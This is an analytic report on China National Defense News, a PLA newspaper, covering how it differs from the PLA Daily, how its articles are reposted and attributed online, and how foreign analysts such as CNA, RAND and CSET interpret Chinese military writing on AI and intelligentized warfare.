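# China National Defense News on intelligentized warfare and military AI

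## What is China National Defense News, and who writes in it about AI?

China National Defense News (中国国防报) is a newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. The newspaper house of the PLA Daily, the Commission's official paper, publishes it. China National Defense News often covers places where the military meets civilian life, such as schools, veterans' offices and provincial military districts. It also carries commentary on artificial intelligence (AI), unmanned systems (crewless aircraft, vehicles, boats and submersibles) and intelligentized warfare, the Chinese term for a coming form of war centred on AI. Analysts abroad read Chinese military newspapers for clues to what the PLA thinks about these subjects. Articles from several papers appear on the same websites, so readers need to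 know which paper an article comes from before drawing conclusions from it.

### Publisher and frequency

The masthead of China National Defense News (2021), from the issue of 16 April, lists the PLA Daily's newspaper house as the sponsor. It also gives the web address of China Military Online, which republishes PLA Daily articles, and a motto that translates roughly as "Follow national security, help build national defence". The newspaper house is under the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department, which owns the PLA Daily and is responsible for ideology, propaganda and personnel. In 2018 the military merged the newspaper house with its book press, television centre and network centre to form the PLA News and Communication Center, though the 2021 masthead still had the old name. The paper therefore belongs to the political side of the PLA, which is separate from the Commission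 departments that plan operations and develop weapons.

The masthead has an issue number but no founding date. The issue of Friday 19 March 2021 was number 4351, and that of Friday 16 April was number 4370. The paper therefore published nineteen issues in four weeks, skipping only one weekday, probably Monday 5 April, a public holiday. At about 250 issues a year, reaching 4370 takes about seventeen and a half years, so the numbering must go back at least to about 2003, and further if the paper came out less often in its early years.

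### Subjects and readers

The front page of 16 April 2021, headed "Ordinary People and National Defence" (百姓与国防), gives a fair idea of what the paper usually covers. In Handan, Hebei, schoolchildren use virtual-reality headsets to "walk" the Long March. A veterans' affairs official in Luohe, Henan, has filled fourteen notebooks with former soldiers' complaints and what came of them. Inner Mongolia has new rules to get the children of border troops into better schools. A photograph shows lecturers from the Heilongjiang Military District telling pupils how China built its aircraft carriers. The opinion column, "Defence Commentary" (国防时评), contains support for martial arts in physical education and concern that in some places fewer young men pass the recruits' medical each year. The lead story on the front page of 19 March is about a 3D cinema that the Inner Mongolia Military District has fitted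 out for its soldiers.

The mixture had not changed much by November 2026. The China National Defense News report *古书院厚植家国情* (2026), roughly "An old academy nurtures love of home and country", describes a school debate at the Ehu Academy in Jiangxi about whether a country that wants to be strong should build up its defences or its economy first. The lecturers there included full-time armed-forces cadres, the local officials who handle conscription and the militia.

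China National Defense News clearly covers defence education, veterans and the provincial military districts regularly. Its coverage of the districts and local cadres includes mobilization, the militia and the reserves, which they are responsible for. There is less evidence that the paper regularly covers foreign militaries. Another website has reprinted a photograph of an American XQ-58 Valkyrie drone credited to the paper, which at least shows that it prints pictures of foreign weapons.

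The stories also suggest that the newspaper is meant for officers in the provincial districts, county recruitment officials, people who work with veterans, teachers, and soldiers' families. Its front pages from March and April 2021 contain no guidance for staff officers on drone swarms.

That officer would do better with the PLA Daily, published since 1 January 1956. The archive company East View, in its *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive*, calls it "a principal authoritative voice" of the PLA and says it gives the official position on matters including military doctrine and technological modernization. East View sells the archive and has no reason to understate the paper's importance, but the PLA Daily's contents support the description. For example, its theory column, "Military Forum" (军事论坛), carried Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng's (2026) *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focus on unmanned precision-strike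 operations"), which sets out a full scheme for attacks by unmanned forces.

One day's reposts illustrate the division of labour between the two papers. On 3 November 2026 People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper, reposted both the report on the Ehu Academy and the PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A brief analysis of how AI adds to combat power"), a piece of military theory. Two articles are too few to establish a pattern, and China National Defense News does publish on AI. Still, the PLA Daily is the best first guess for the source of an unlabelled piece of Chinese theory about AI in war.

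The two newspapers differ in rank and audience, but neither is independent, and the same authorities control both. In *中共新聞媒體在軍事事務變革中扮演的角色與作用*, the Taiwanese journalism scholar Hsu Hui-ping (2005) studied the Chinese military media during a period of military reform. Hsu found that they served as the Party's mouthpiece, a means of political education for the troops and a propaganda tool, and that they had also become a way of fighting in their own right, as part of informatized war.

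### Informatization, intelligentization and intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernization into stages. Mechanization came first, with engines and armour, followed by informatization (信息化), which is built on networks, sensors and precision weapons. Intelligentization (智能化) means the use of AI and related technologies throughout a military's weapons, command and training. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the American institute RAND similarly describe it as integrating AI into military operations and strategy, and they treat integration as the key to the whole programme. On this view, buying a drone is not intelligentization, but connecting it to the rest of the force so that software can find and distribute targets comes much closer.

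Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the form of war these writers expect to follow informatized war. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* ("The PLA's understanding of intelligentized warfare and its lessons"), by Hsieh Yu-lin (2020) in a Taiwanese air force journal, describes the sequence as the PLA sees it: war with cold weapons, war with firearms, mechanized war, informatized war and, as the fifth generation, intelligentized war. Hsieh judged that the PLA was still watching, exploring and experimenting.

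Intelligentized warfare has become steadily more prominent in official Chinese documents. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare was only "on the horizon". The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, also discusses the subject, but it is meant for teaching officers, and the white paper's careful wording is a better guide to policy at the time. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In March 2026 a military spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities of the defence budget for the first time, as the Global Times reporter Guo Yuandan (2026) noted in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读* ("Defence spending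 mentions 'intelligentization' for the first time").

Zhang Junshe, a military commentator whom Guo interviewed, said that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started intelligentization. Hsieh had written something similar from Taiwan six years earlier. At the end of 2024, the PLA's strategic guideline, which sets out the kind of war it must be ready to win, still specified informatized wars. Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a study of China's military intelligentization for a Taiwanese defence institute, thought that the PLA might change this to intelligentized wars.

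### The bylines

It is not possible to name with confidence a regular AI author at China National Defense News or a column that carries its AI commentary. Two front pages from spring 2021 show what sorts of people write for the paper. Staff reporters write much of the news, sometimes jointly with someone at the scene. More comes from special correspondents (特约通讯员), who typically have another job and send in reports from their own unit or town. Outside contributors write opinion. The only writer named on both pages is He Zhiguo, a staff reporter who covers the Inner Mongolia Military District and wrote about the cinema and the school places. No military academics appear on either page.

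Signed articles on AI and drones that may look like this paper's work often turn out to be from another source. The table lists some of the 2021 bylines alongside three such articles from 2026.

| Byline | Kind of writer | Post or institution as printed | Newspaper | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Zhiguo | Staff reporter | Reporter | China National Defense News | Inner Mongolia Military District | 2 |
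| Wang He, with Li Shuling | Staff reporter with a contributor | Reporter (Wang) | China National Defense News | Virtual reality in Handan's schools | 1 |
| Lü Yanhai | Staff reporter | Reporter | China National Defense News | Carrier lecture in Heilongjiang (photograph) | 1 |
| Wang Shigang, with Li Shiwei | Special correspondent with a contributor | Special correspondent (Wang) | China National Defense News | Veterans in Luohe | 1 |
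| Yu Yuanlai | Opinion contributor | None | China National Defense News | Physical education | 1 |
| Wang and Yan | Not stated | None | PLA Daily | Unmanned precision strikes | 1 |
| Zhang Xiaoxue and Chen Zhihua | Not stated | None | PLA Daily | AI in reconnaissance drones | 1 |
| Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming | Military academics | School of Military Management, National Defense University | Science and Technology Daily | The rise of unmanned forces | 1 |

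The table lists no ranks because the newspapers printed none. The two PLA Daily articles don't name an institution either. A foreign reader cannot tell from the page whether Wang Jun is a senior strategist or a junior instructor, and that directly affects how much weight the article will carry.

### From the printed page to the repost

Articles first appear in print, and China Military Online carries the same pages as an electronic edition. The site also posts articles as separate web pages early on the day of publication. The Military Forum piece, for example, went up at 6:39 a.m. Other Chinese news sites then copy the articles from there, often within hours.

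The source line under the headline shows which newspaper a web article came from. For example, the line for Zhang Xiaoxue and Chen Zhihua (2026), *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展*, an article on how AI is changing reconnaissance drones, reads 中国军网-解放军报 ("China Military Online – PLA Daily"), followed by the names of the two authors, the editor responsible and the time of publication. The second half of the label is needed to identify the newspaper, because the website draws on more than one.

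Reposts often omit the newspaper's name. When People's Daily Online copied China Military Online's *无人机作战技术加速演进* (2026) ("Drone combat technology evolves faster") in July 2026, it gave only China Military Online as the source, so readers can't tell from the label which newspaper, if any, the article came from. Sometimes other details identify the newspaper. Guangming Online, another national news site, used the same label that month for the PLA Daily's *当无人机拥有“智慧大脑”后* (2026) ("When drones have a 'smart brain'"), but its headline began with "PLA Daily", and the label linked to page 11 of the newspaper's electronic edition for that day.

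An article's section on China Military Online does not show which of the two papers it came from. The site's copy of the "smart brain" article is in the section on foreign militaries, but the article is from PLA Daily, the more doctrinal of the two. The same section has also carried *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, on AI and the support of commanders, and *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, on the American military's Maven AI system. Their subjects and their place on the site don't show that either came from China National Defense News.

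A program that collects these articles using the "author" field in China Military Online's metadata will also list web editors as the writers, because that field holds the editor's name. For the Military Forum piece, it contains Shang Xiaomin's name, while Wang and Yan are listed under "reporter".

The easiest mistake is to take a picture credit for the source of an article. In January 2026 Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times, carried *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* by Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), on the rise of unmanned forces in many countries. The text came from Science and Technology Daily, a civilian newspaper, but the page names that source only at the very end, after a second photograph from the Xinhua news agency. China National Defense News appears near the top, just after the opening paragraph, in the credit for the first photograph. That photograph's caption reads "American XQ-58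 'Valkyrie' drone (lower left)", although the photograph stands alone, which suggests that Huanqiu cut it out of a larger newspaper layout. A hurried reader who finds the page by searching for China National Defense News will attribute the article to it, since the subject suits the paper and Pei and Shi teach or study at a military university.

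## What do its articles say about AI and unmanned systems in war?

There is not yet enough evidence to say. A search for China National Defense News articles on AI and unmanned systems, mainly from 2025 and 2026, confirmed none. Two searches of news sites and five of the wider web found no article with the newspaper's name in its source line, and seven articles on the subject from July to November 2026 all came from the PLA Daily. The closest matches were the photograph credit in Pei and Shi's article and "Drone combat technology evolves faster", whose newspaper is unknown.

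A short search confirmed no China National Defense News articles on AI or unmanned systems in war, so this section cannot list the paper's main arguments, explain one step by step or trace how they have changed. The paper may still have published on the subject, because the search did not cover its own electronic pages or its older articles.

### What the PLA Daily articles argue

The PLA Daily's articles can't substitute for the missing China National Defense News articles, but any confirmed article would need to be compared with them. The PLA Daily articles also differ a good deal from one another.

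Some articles mostly describe foreign armies. Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College argue in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, published on 12 October, that AI is changing how armies support their commanders, from gathering intelligence to checking the damage after a strike. Nearly all their evidence is foreign, including Marichka, a Ukrainian program that compares the two sides' forces, estimates losses and draws up several plans, while the commander still chooses the objective, the timing and the troops. They also cite unnamed reports that a ten-person Ukrainian drone team defeated two NATO battalions in a simulated fight during a 2025 exercise.

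Li and Ji then warn that as algorithms take over more of the assessment of strikes in future wars, the consequences of a mistake will grow with the algorithms' speed. They briefly recommend human review, a traceable chain of responsibility, and better data flow between the parts of a force.

By contrast, Wang and Yan's article on unmanned precision strikes, published on 29 October, cites no foreign army, war or test and consists mostly of recommendations. Wang and Yan want drones that are cheap, expendable and mass-produced, with modular parts and 3D printing to keep costs down. They say forces should send the drones deep into the enemy's defences and accept the losses, because no crews are at risk. The main targets are command centres, air-defence sites and the enemy's capacity to sustain a war. Wang and Yan assert, without offering evidence, that large numbers of drones combined with software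 will overcome traditional defences.

The articles also put different weight on human control. Wang and Yan want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear and do not discuss what happens when the software picks the wrong target. The July "smart brain" article warned that algorithmic misjudgement could cause disastrous accidental strikes, and concluded that algorithms cannot replace humans in making the final decision.

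Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) try to combine machine autonomy with final human control in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, an article of 12 November on how combat systems become intelligentized. They expect AI to improve parts of the existing system first, then force a reorganization of command and units, and finally let the system learn and adapt by itself. Over the same period, people would move from approving each step to supervising, and possibly to standing outside the decision loop. Their most concrete safeguard is that a system should automatically hand a decision to a person when it has low confidence in its own answer, though this would not catch errors made with high confidence.

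*军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), published on 1 October, argues that organization matters as much as technology. It opens by arguing that a technical lead does not automatically become fighting power, and that the changes muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons brought to war also depended on organization, tactics and command. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an article on trends in military intelligentization published three weeks later, opens with a different emphasis, quoting Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology, once armies use it, forces changes in how they fight, often against their commanders' will.

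### Whom the recommendations address

Some of the newspaper's articles make recommendations without naming the PLA. Wang and Yan write that it is necessary to reshape how unmanned equipment is built and used, but they don't say who should do it. Zhang and Chen, in their article on reconnaissance drones, say "each country" must develop core technologies and new joint tactics to suit its own needs. Li and Ji also don't say who their closing advice is for.

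Such advice in a PLA newspaper is presumably meant for the PLA, and Wang and Yan's article is hard to read any other way. The inference is weaker for Zhang and Chen's article, because its advice is general enough for any air force. A translation that adds "the PLA must" makes the original look more like an instruction than it is.

### Whether the two papers differ

Without confirmed articles from China National Defense News, we can't tell whether its coverage is more cautious or less prescriptive than the PLA Daily's. One or two articles would not be enough, because articles in a single newspaper can differ widely. Li and Ji's survey of foreign armies and Wang and Yan's plan for drone attacks appeared in the same newspaper within three weeks, and they have little in common in tone or evidence. A fair comparison would match articles of the same kind, such as foreign-military surveys from both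 papers.

A difference in subject seems more likely, given China National Defense News's regular coverage of provincial military districts and local cadres. The PLA Daily articles by Li and Ji, Wang and Yan, Zhang and Chen, and Sheng and colleagues do not discuss the militia or mobilization, and neither does the "smart brain" article. Wang and Yan come closest when they recommend adapting mature commercial technology and manufacturing methods to build drones cheaply. China National Defense News would be well suited to cover how a county would find the pilots, repair shops and civilian drones for such a war, and its electronic pages would be the place to look for that coverage.

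## How do analysts abroad use these articles, and what can the articles prove?

China National Defense News seems to have published on AI in war, at least in 2019, but analysts abroad have hardly used its articles. The evidence is in the references of *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan of the American research centre CNA. The study drew on 52 articles by Chinese writers, of which 69 per cent came from the PLA Daily and 6 per cent, or three articles, came from China National Defense News.

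Dong Jianmin wrote one of the three, dated 12 June 2019. Dong Wei and Gao Kai wrote another that month, and Xu, Huang and Yuan wrote the third, dated 27 November 2019. CNA's references list a fourth article, by Shi and Zhan from 30 September 2020, as PLA Daily, but its web address contains "gfbmap", which China National Defense News uses for its electronic pages. If the address is right, four of the 52 articles come from the newspaper. The articles have not been checked to see whether they support CNA's claims, so for now they are evidence only that the newspaper covered the subject, not of what it argued.

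The other main studies cite no article under the name China National Defense News. In February 2019, Brent Eastwood, a former US Army infantry officer, described Chinese ideas about "intelligent operations" in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, an article in China Brief, which is published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Eastwood relied on the PLA Daily and the Xinhua news agency. The article's definition of intelligent operations comes from a March 2018 Xinhua item. Xinhua also reposts articles from military newspapers, so another outlet may have printed the item first.

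Bresnick (2024) used journals and cited neither the PLA Daily nor China National Defense News in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) deliberately used only the PLA Daily. Wang and colleagues at RAND cited about twenty PLA Daily articles and none from China National Defense News.

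| Study | Chinese texts | Main sources | From China National Defense News |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Brief | A handful | PLA Daily, Xinhua | 0 |
| CNA | 52 | PLA Daily | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Bresnick | 130 | Academic and defence-industry journals | 0 |
| Takagi | About 370 | PLA Daily | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 | 16 journals, PLA Daily, state media | 0 |

Anyone repeating the count could confuse publications with similar names. Nine of the papers that Bresnick examined most closely came from *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), a journal whose title shares only two characters with the newspaper's.

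### What the studies found

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, surveyed all the military-theory articles that the PLA Daily published in 2023. There were about 370, and 132 of them, a little over a third, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty discussed AI in military decisions, and 27 discussed unmanned weapons. Fourteen dealt with "cognitive domain operations", which try to shape what people believe, and ten dealt with battlefield awareness. Some writers expected AI to advise commanders at first, then draft whole operational plans, and finally direct the fighting as well.

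The newspaper also printed many warnings about biased training data, enemy deception, weapons that act against their operators' intentions, and wars that escalate faster than politicians can react. Takagi concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of the dangers but was pressing on because it expected AI to produce new forms of war, in which many old problems would no longer matter. One argument was that those problems would be like the horse manure on London's streets, which stopped mattering once motor cars arrived. The comparison doesn't help much with the dangers on Takagi's list, since a problem like biased training data comes with the new technology, whereas manure came with the old one.

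Takagi also gives more precise numbers for the hopes about military AI than for the fears. Forty articles discuss decision-making, but Takagi says only that "many" or "some" mention the dangers, and a reader can't tell whether that means ten or sixty.

Wang and colleagues, who covered January 2024 to July 2025, found that PLA writers mainly wanted to use AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The research fell into four areas: putting AI into each step, getting many machines to work together, moving data between them, and combining information from land, sea, air and other domains. Logistics also came up often. The writers admitted that data is scarce, algorithms are inadequate and commanders know too little about AI.

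The RAND team started with some journals, added others as they went, and used abstracts or summaries when the full text was not online. They defend the selection partly by arguing that its research directions match the PLA's stated goals. That argument is somewhat circular if the aim is to find out what the PLA is really working on.

Bresnick's study is now a record of what Chinese experts thought between 2020 and 2022. Of 130 journal articles on military AI, 59 discussed obstacles. Many of these experts feared the PLA was still behind the American military. They doubted the PLA's ability to protect its networks, keep communications working in a major war, and build AI systems that commanders could trust. They also criticized its data, sensors and testing methods. Some thought untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, or kill civilians and friendly troops.

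Wang and colleagues found little about escalation in the PLA's publications, while Takagi and Bresnick both found the subject in their material. Wang and colleagues raised the possibility of a blind spot, but also suggested that PLA researchers might discuss escalation in classified journals or leave it to civilians. Much of the difference probably comes from where the studies looked. Most of the sixteen journals RAND used are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an article on crisis stability would be out of place. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which were bound to find such articles. To support a claim that the PLA neglects a risk, a study therefore needs to sample publications where that risk could reasonably come up.

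### From one article to the whole military

Analysts who treat a newspaper article as evidence of what the PLA thinks do so because the military controls the newspaper, its editors vet the text, and the authors are often PLA scholars.

Nobody disputes that the PLA controls both newspapers, which belong to its political side. Their editors do vet articles, but a political editor can only judge whether an article departs from the Party's line, and has no special way of knowing whether a drone swarm would work. Editors also approve articles that disagree with each other, as those in the PLA Daily did in 2026 over human control. CNA had likewise found an ongoing debate among Chinese writers about the effects of AI on war. Publication therefore cannot mean that the PLA has adopted every view in that debate.

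Not all the writers whom analysts cite are PLA scholars. Wang and colleagues cite PLA Daily writers who include officers in an air-defence brigade as well as staff of military universities and the Academy of Military Sciences. Of the 59 papers Bresnick reviewed, only 20 came from people affiliated with the PLA or its academies, while 16 came from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities.

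Some authors write for several outlets. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming co-wrote a PLA Daily article on autonomous weapons in 2024 and wrote for Science and Technology Daily in 2026. A Gao Kai who wrote about precision strikes for the PLA Daily in January 2025 may be the Gao Kai whom CNA cites from China National Defense News in 2019, but the name is common.

Even if every step of the inference is sound, "PLA thinking" can mean either the range of opinions inside the PLA or the institution's settled view. An article by a serving officer is good evidence that an opinion falls within that range, but usually weak evidence that the institution has adopted it.

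Major General Zeng Haiqing's PLA Daily article of May 2024 shows how easy it is to mistake a respectable opinion for evidence of what the PLA will buy. Wang and colleagues quote Zeng on "instant kills" and again on cheap drone swarms, as an example of what high-ranking PLA members think. Zeng's rank suggests that the opinion is respectable. But Zeng was writing from the Henan Provincial Military District, and a post concerned with local mobilization doesn't imply a say in which drones the PLA buys.

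The RAND team also conclude that "many PLA decisionmakers" are starting to recognize the difficulties of adopting AI. Their evidence is mostly journal and newspaper articles, with some public statements by senior officers. Bresnick, working from similar material, takes the safer course of making no claim about the authors' influence within the PLA.

News reports can claim more than the articles support. In January 2019 The Washington Times (2019) reported that a Chinese military newspaper had outlined how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI, citing a PLA Daily article by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University. Eastwood also read an article by Li from that month, though it may have been a different one, since the dates differ by a few days. Eastwood found predictions about algorithms and a battlefield "cloud brain" but no concrete steps for achieving it, so the article is hard to call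 a plan.

A headline can also attribute one account's commentary to the Chinese military as a whole. In February 2025 Junzhengping Studio, a commentary account on the Chinese platform WeChat, attacked Google for dropping its ban on AI weapons. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported the piece under nearly the same title, but added "Chinese Military:" at the front.

### Which publications carry the most authority

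The strategic guideline, defence white papers and the Party's five-year plans carry the most weight as statements of doctrine, because they are official documents that commit the institution. Textbooks from the PLA's universities come next, followed by the PLA Daily, which RAND calls the PLA's flagship newspaper. An article in China National Defense News should count for somewhat less than one in the PLA Daily on doctrine, but it might count for more on the militia or local mobilization.

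Specialist journals are the least representative of the institution's position, but they may be more candid. Wang and colleagues think that political correctness matters more in news and opinion pieces, which may leave out weaknesses that would embarrass the Party. Analysts should therefore start with newspapers to learn the official line and with journals to learn what is going wrong.

### What an article can establish

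Analysts draw four different conclusions from these articles, and each needs its own evidence. The first, that a subject is getting attention, needs a count such as Takagi's. Even a count can be misleading, because Xi Jinping used the word "intelligentization" three times at the Party congress of October 2022, which gave military writers a good reason to use it in 2023 whatever they were working on. Takagi gives no figure for earlier years, so the count can't show whether attention was growing.

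A single article is enough to show that an opinion is permitted. Any one of the three China National Defense News articles that CNA cites could show this, once someone has read it. But an opinion's absence from the newspaper doesn't show that it is forbidden, because it may be missing for lack of interest.

Even a large number of articles on intelligentized warfare doesn't prove that the PLA has adopted an official concept of it. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. Three years later, Bresnick noted that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, although Chinese strategists and academics had produced thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles. CNA predicted that the PLA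 would adopt AI and autonomy while the debate continued. The Party's 2025 call for faster intelligentization fits that forecast but doesn't show which of the competing ideas prevailed.

Analysts need evidence from equipment or units to show that a capability exists. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses. In the PLA's publications, they found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up battlefield decisions or gets machines to fight together. They do mention a state television programme of January 2026 in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested swarms, with one operator controlling more than 200 drones. The programme is better evidence than a theory article, but state television chose what to show, and a test flight doesn't establish how the swarms would perform in battle.

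### Objections to using the articles at all

Readers can fairly object that a signed article is only one person's opinion. Bassler and Noon concede that the writings are "not authoritative", but think they still offer a glimpse of potential PLA thinking. Analysts can best answer the objection by looking for ideas that recur among authors with no obvious connection. Complaints about data, for example, appear both in the journals Bresnick reviewed, from 2020 to 2022, and in the material RAND reviewed, from 2024 and 2025. This recurrence is stronger evidence of a real worry than any one article.

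Propaganda is a more serious problem because it biases many articles in the same direction. However, it distorts boasts more than complaints. An author in a military publication has little to gain by inventing weaknesses, so an admission of weakness deserves more weight than a promise. Bresnick also treats recommendations as signs of weakness, since openly criticizing the PLA could damage an author's career. This is reasonable in moderation, but every military wants better sensors, so a recommendation to improve them doesn't prove that the current ones are bad.

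The articles could also be signals to foreign governments. Bresnick thinks deliberate deception is unlikely in journals, because contributors are writing for other Chinese specialists. This argument is weaker for newspapers, because Xinhua and Guangming Online republish many PLA Daily articles on AI, and editors presumably know that foreigners read them.

Some of the material in these articles is borrowed from foreign sources. Zeng Zilin's article on the American military's difficulties in adopting AI is one of Bresnick's most frequently cited sources, with at least a dozen endnotes. Bresnick says that the study distinguishes China's own problems from general ones, and readers need to keep that distinction in mind. A reviewer of the study also suspected that one Chinese author's warning about cyberattacks leading to armed conflict came from American literature. American analysts therefore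 risk finding American ideas in Chinese and reporting them as Chinese thinking. Articles on foreign armies can still show which foreign developments interest the PLA, and the recommendations at the end are usually the best place to look for the author's own view.

Selective quotation is easier to fix, since a study can at least state how it chose its articles and how many of them disagree with the ones it quotes. Bassler and Noon quote one author who expects *Star Wars* to "become a reality", and a reader who saw only such lines would think Chinese strategists credulous. Takagi's year of articles gives a fairer picture because it includes warnings as well as enthusiasm.

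Translation can change the strength of a claim. Before the military parade of September 2025, a People's Daily headline described the weapons' levels of informatization and intelligentization as 较高, "fairly high". RAND translated this as "high levels". Bresnick points out that 安全 can mean either safety or security, so readers need the context to know whether a sentence about an AI system's 安全 concerns accidents or hackers. Bresnick's own list of search terms gives 威慑, "deterrence", as the Chinese for "nuclear weapons". Either the list contains an error or the search never used the Chinese term for nuclear weapons. Printing the original beside the translation, as both studies often do, lets readers catch these problems.

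### Checking the articles against other evidence

Analysts can check the articles against doctrine, provided that the document they use really is doctrine. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* marked "a decisive doctrinal turn" towards intelligentized warfare. The *Science of Military Strategy* is a teaching text, so it shows that the idea had reached the classroom, which is more than a newspaper article can show. But it did not determine what the PLA had to prepare for. The strategic guideline does that, and it still had not changed by the end of 2024.

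Procurement is better evidence of practice, because an organization that pays for something probably means to use it. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, finds that the PLA has shown clear interest in the technology, has designed systems that use it, and has "likely" bought some. Newspaper articles can support the finding about interest. The other two findings need technical papers, patents or contracts, and even a contract doesn't show that the product works.

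Changes to the PLA's organization are also hard to fake. Wang and colleagues point to the Information Support Force, which the PLA created in April 2024 to run its networks, and to the engineering university that the force gained the following year, which teaches big data and "intelligent vision". They also cite the 2025 parade, where the PLA displayed unmanned systems. A parade proves that the equipment exists and that the leadership wants people to see it, but exercises are better evidence of whether units can use it. The RAND team recommends following exercises and the arrival of new unmanned systems in units, partly because the PLA needs both in order to collect the data that its researchers say is missing.

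Researchers still don't know how often the PLA puts ideas from its publications into practice, and the RAND team leave that question to future research. Such research would best start with older articles. The three that CNA cites from China National Defense News are now seven years old, old enough to compare their predictions with what the PLA has since bought, organized and practised.
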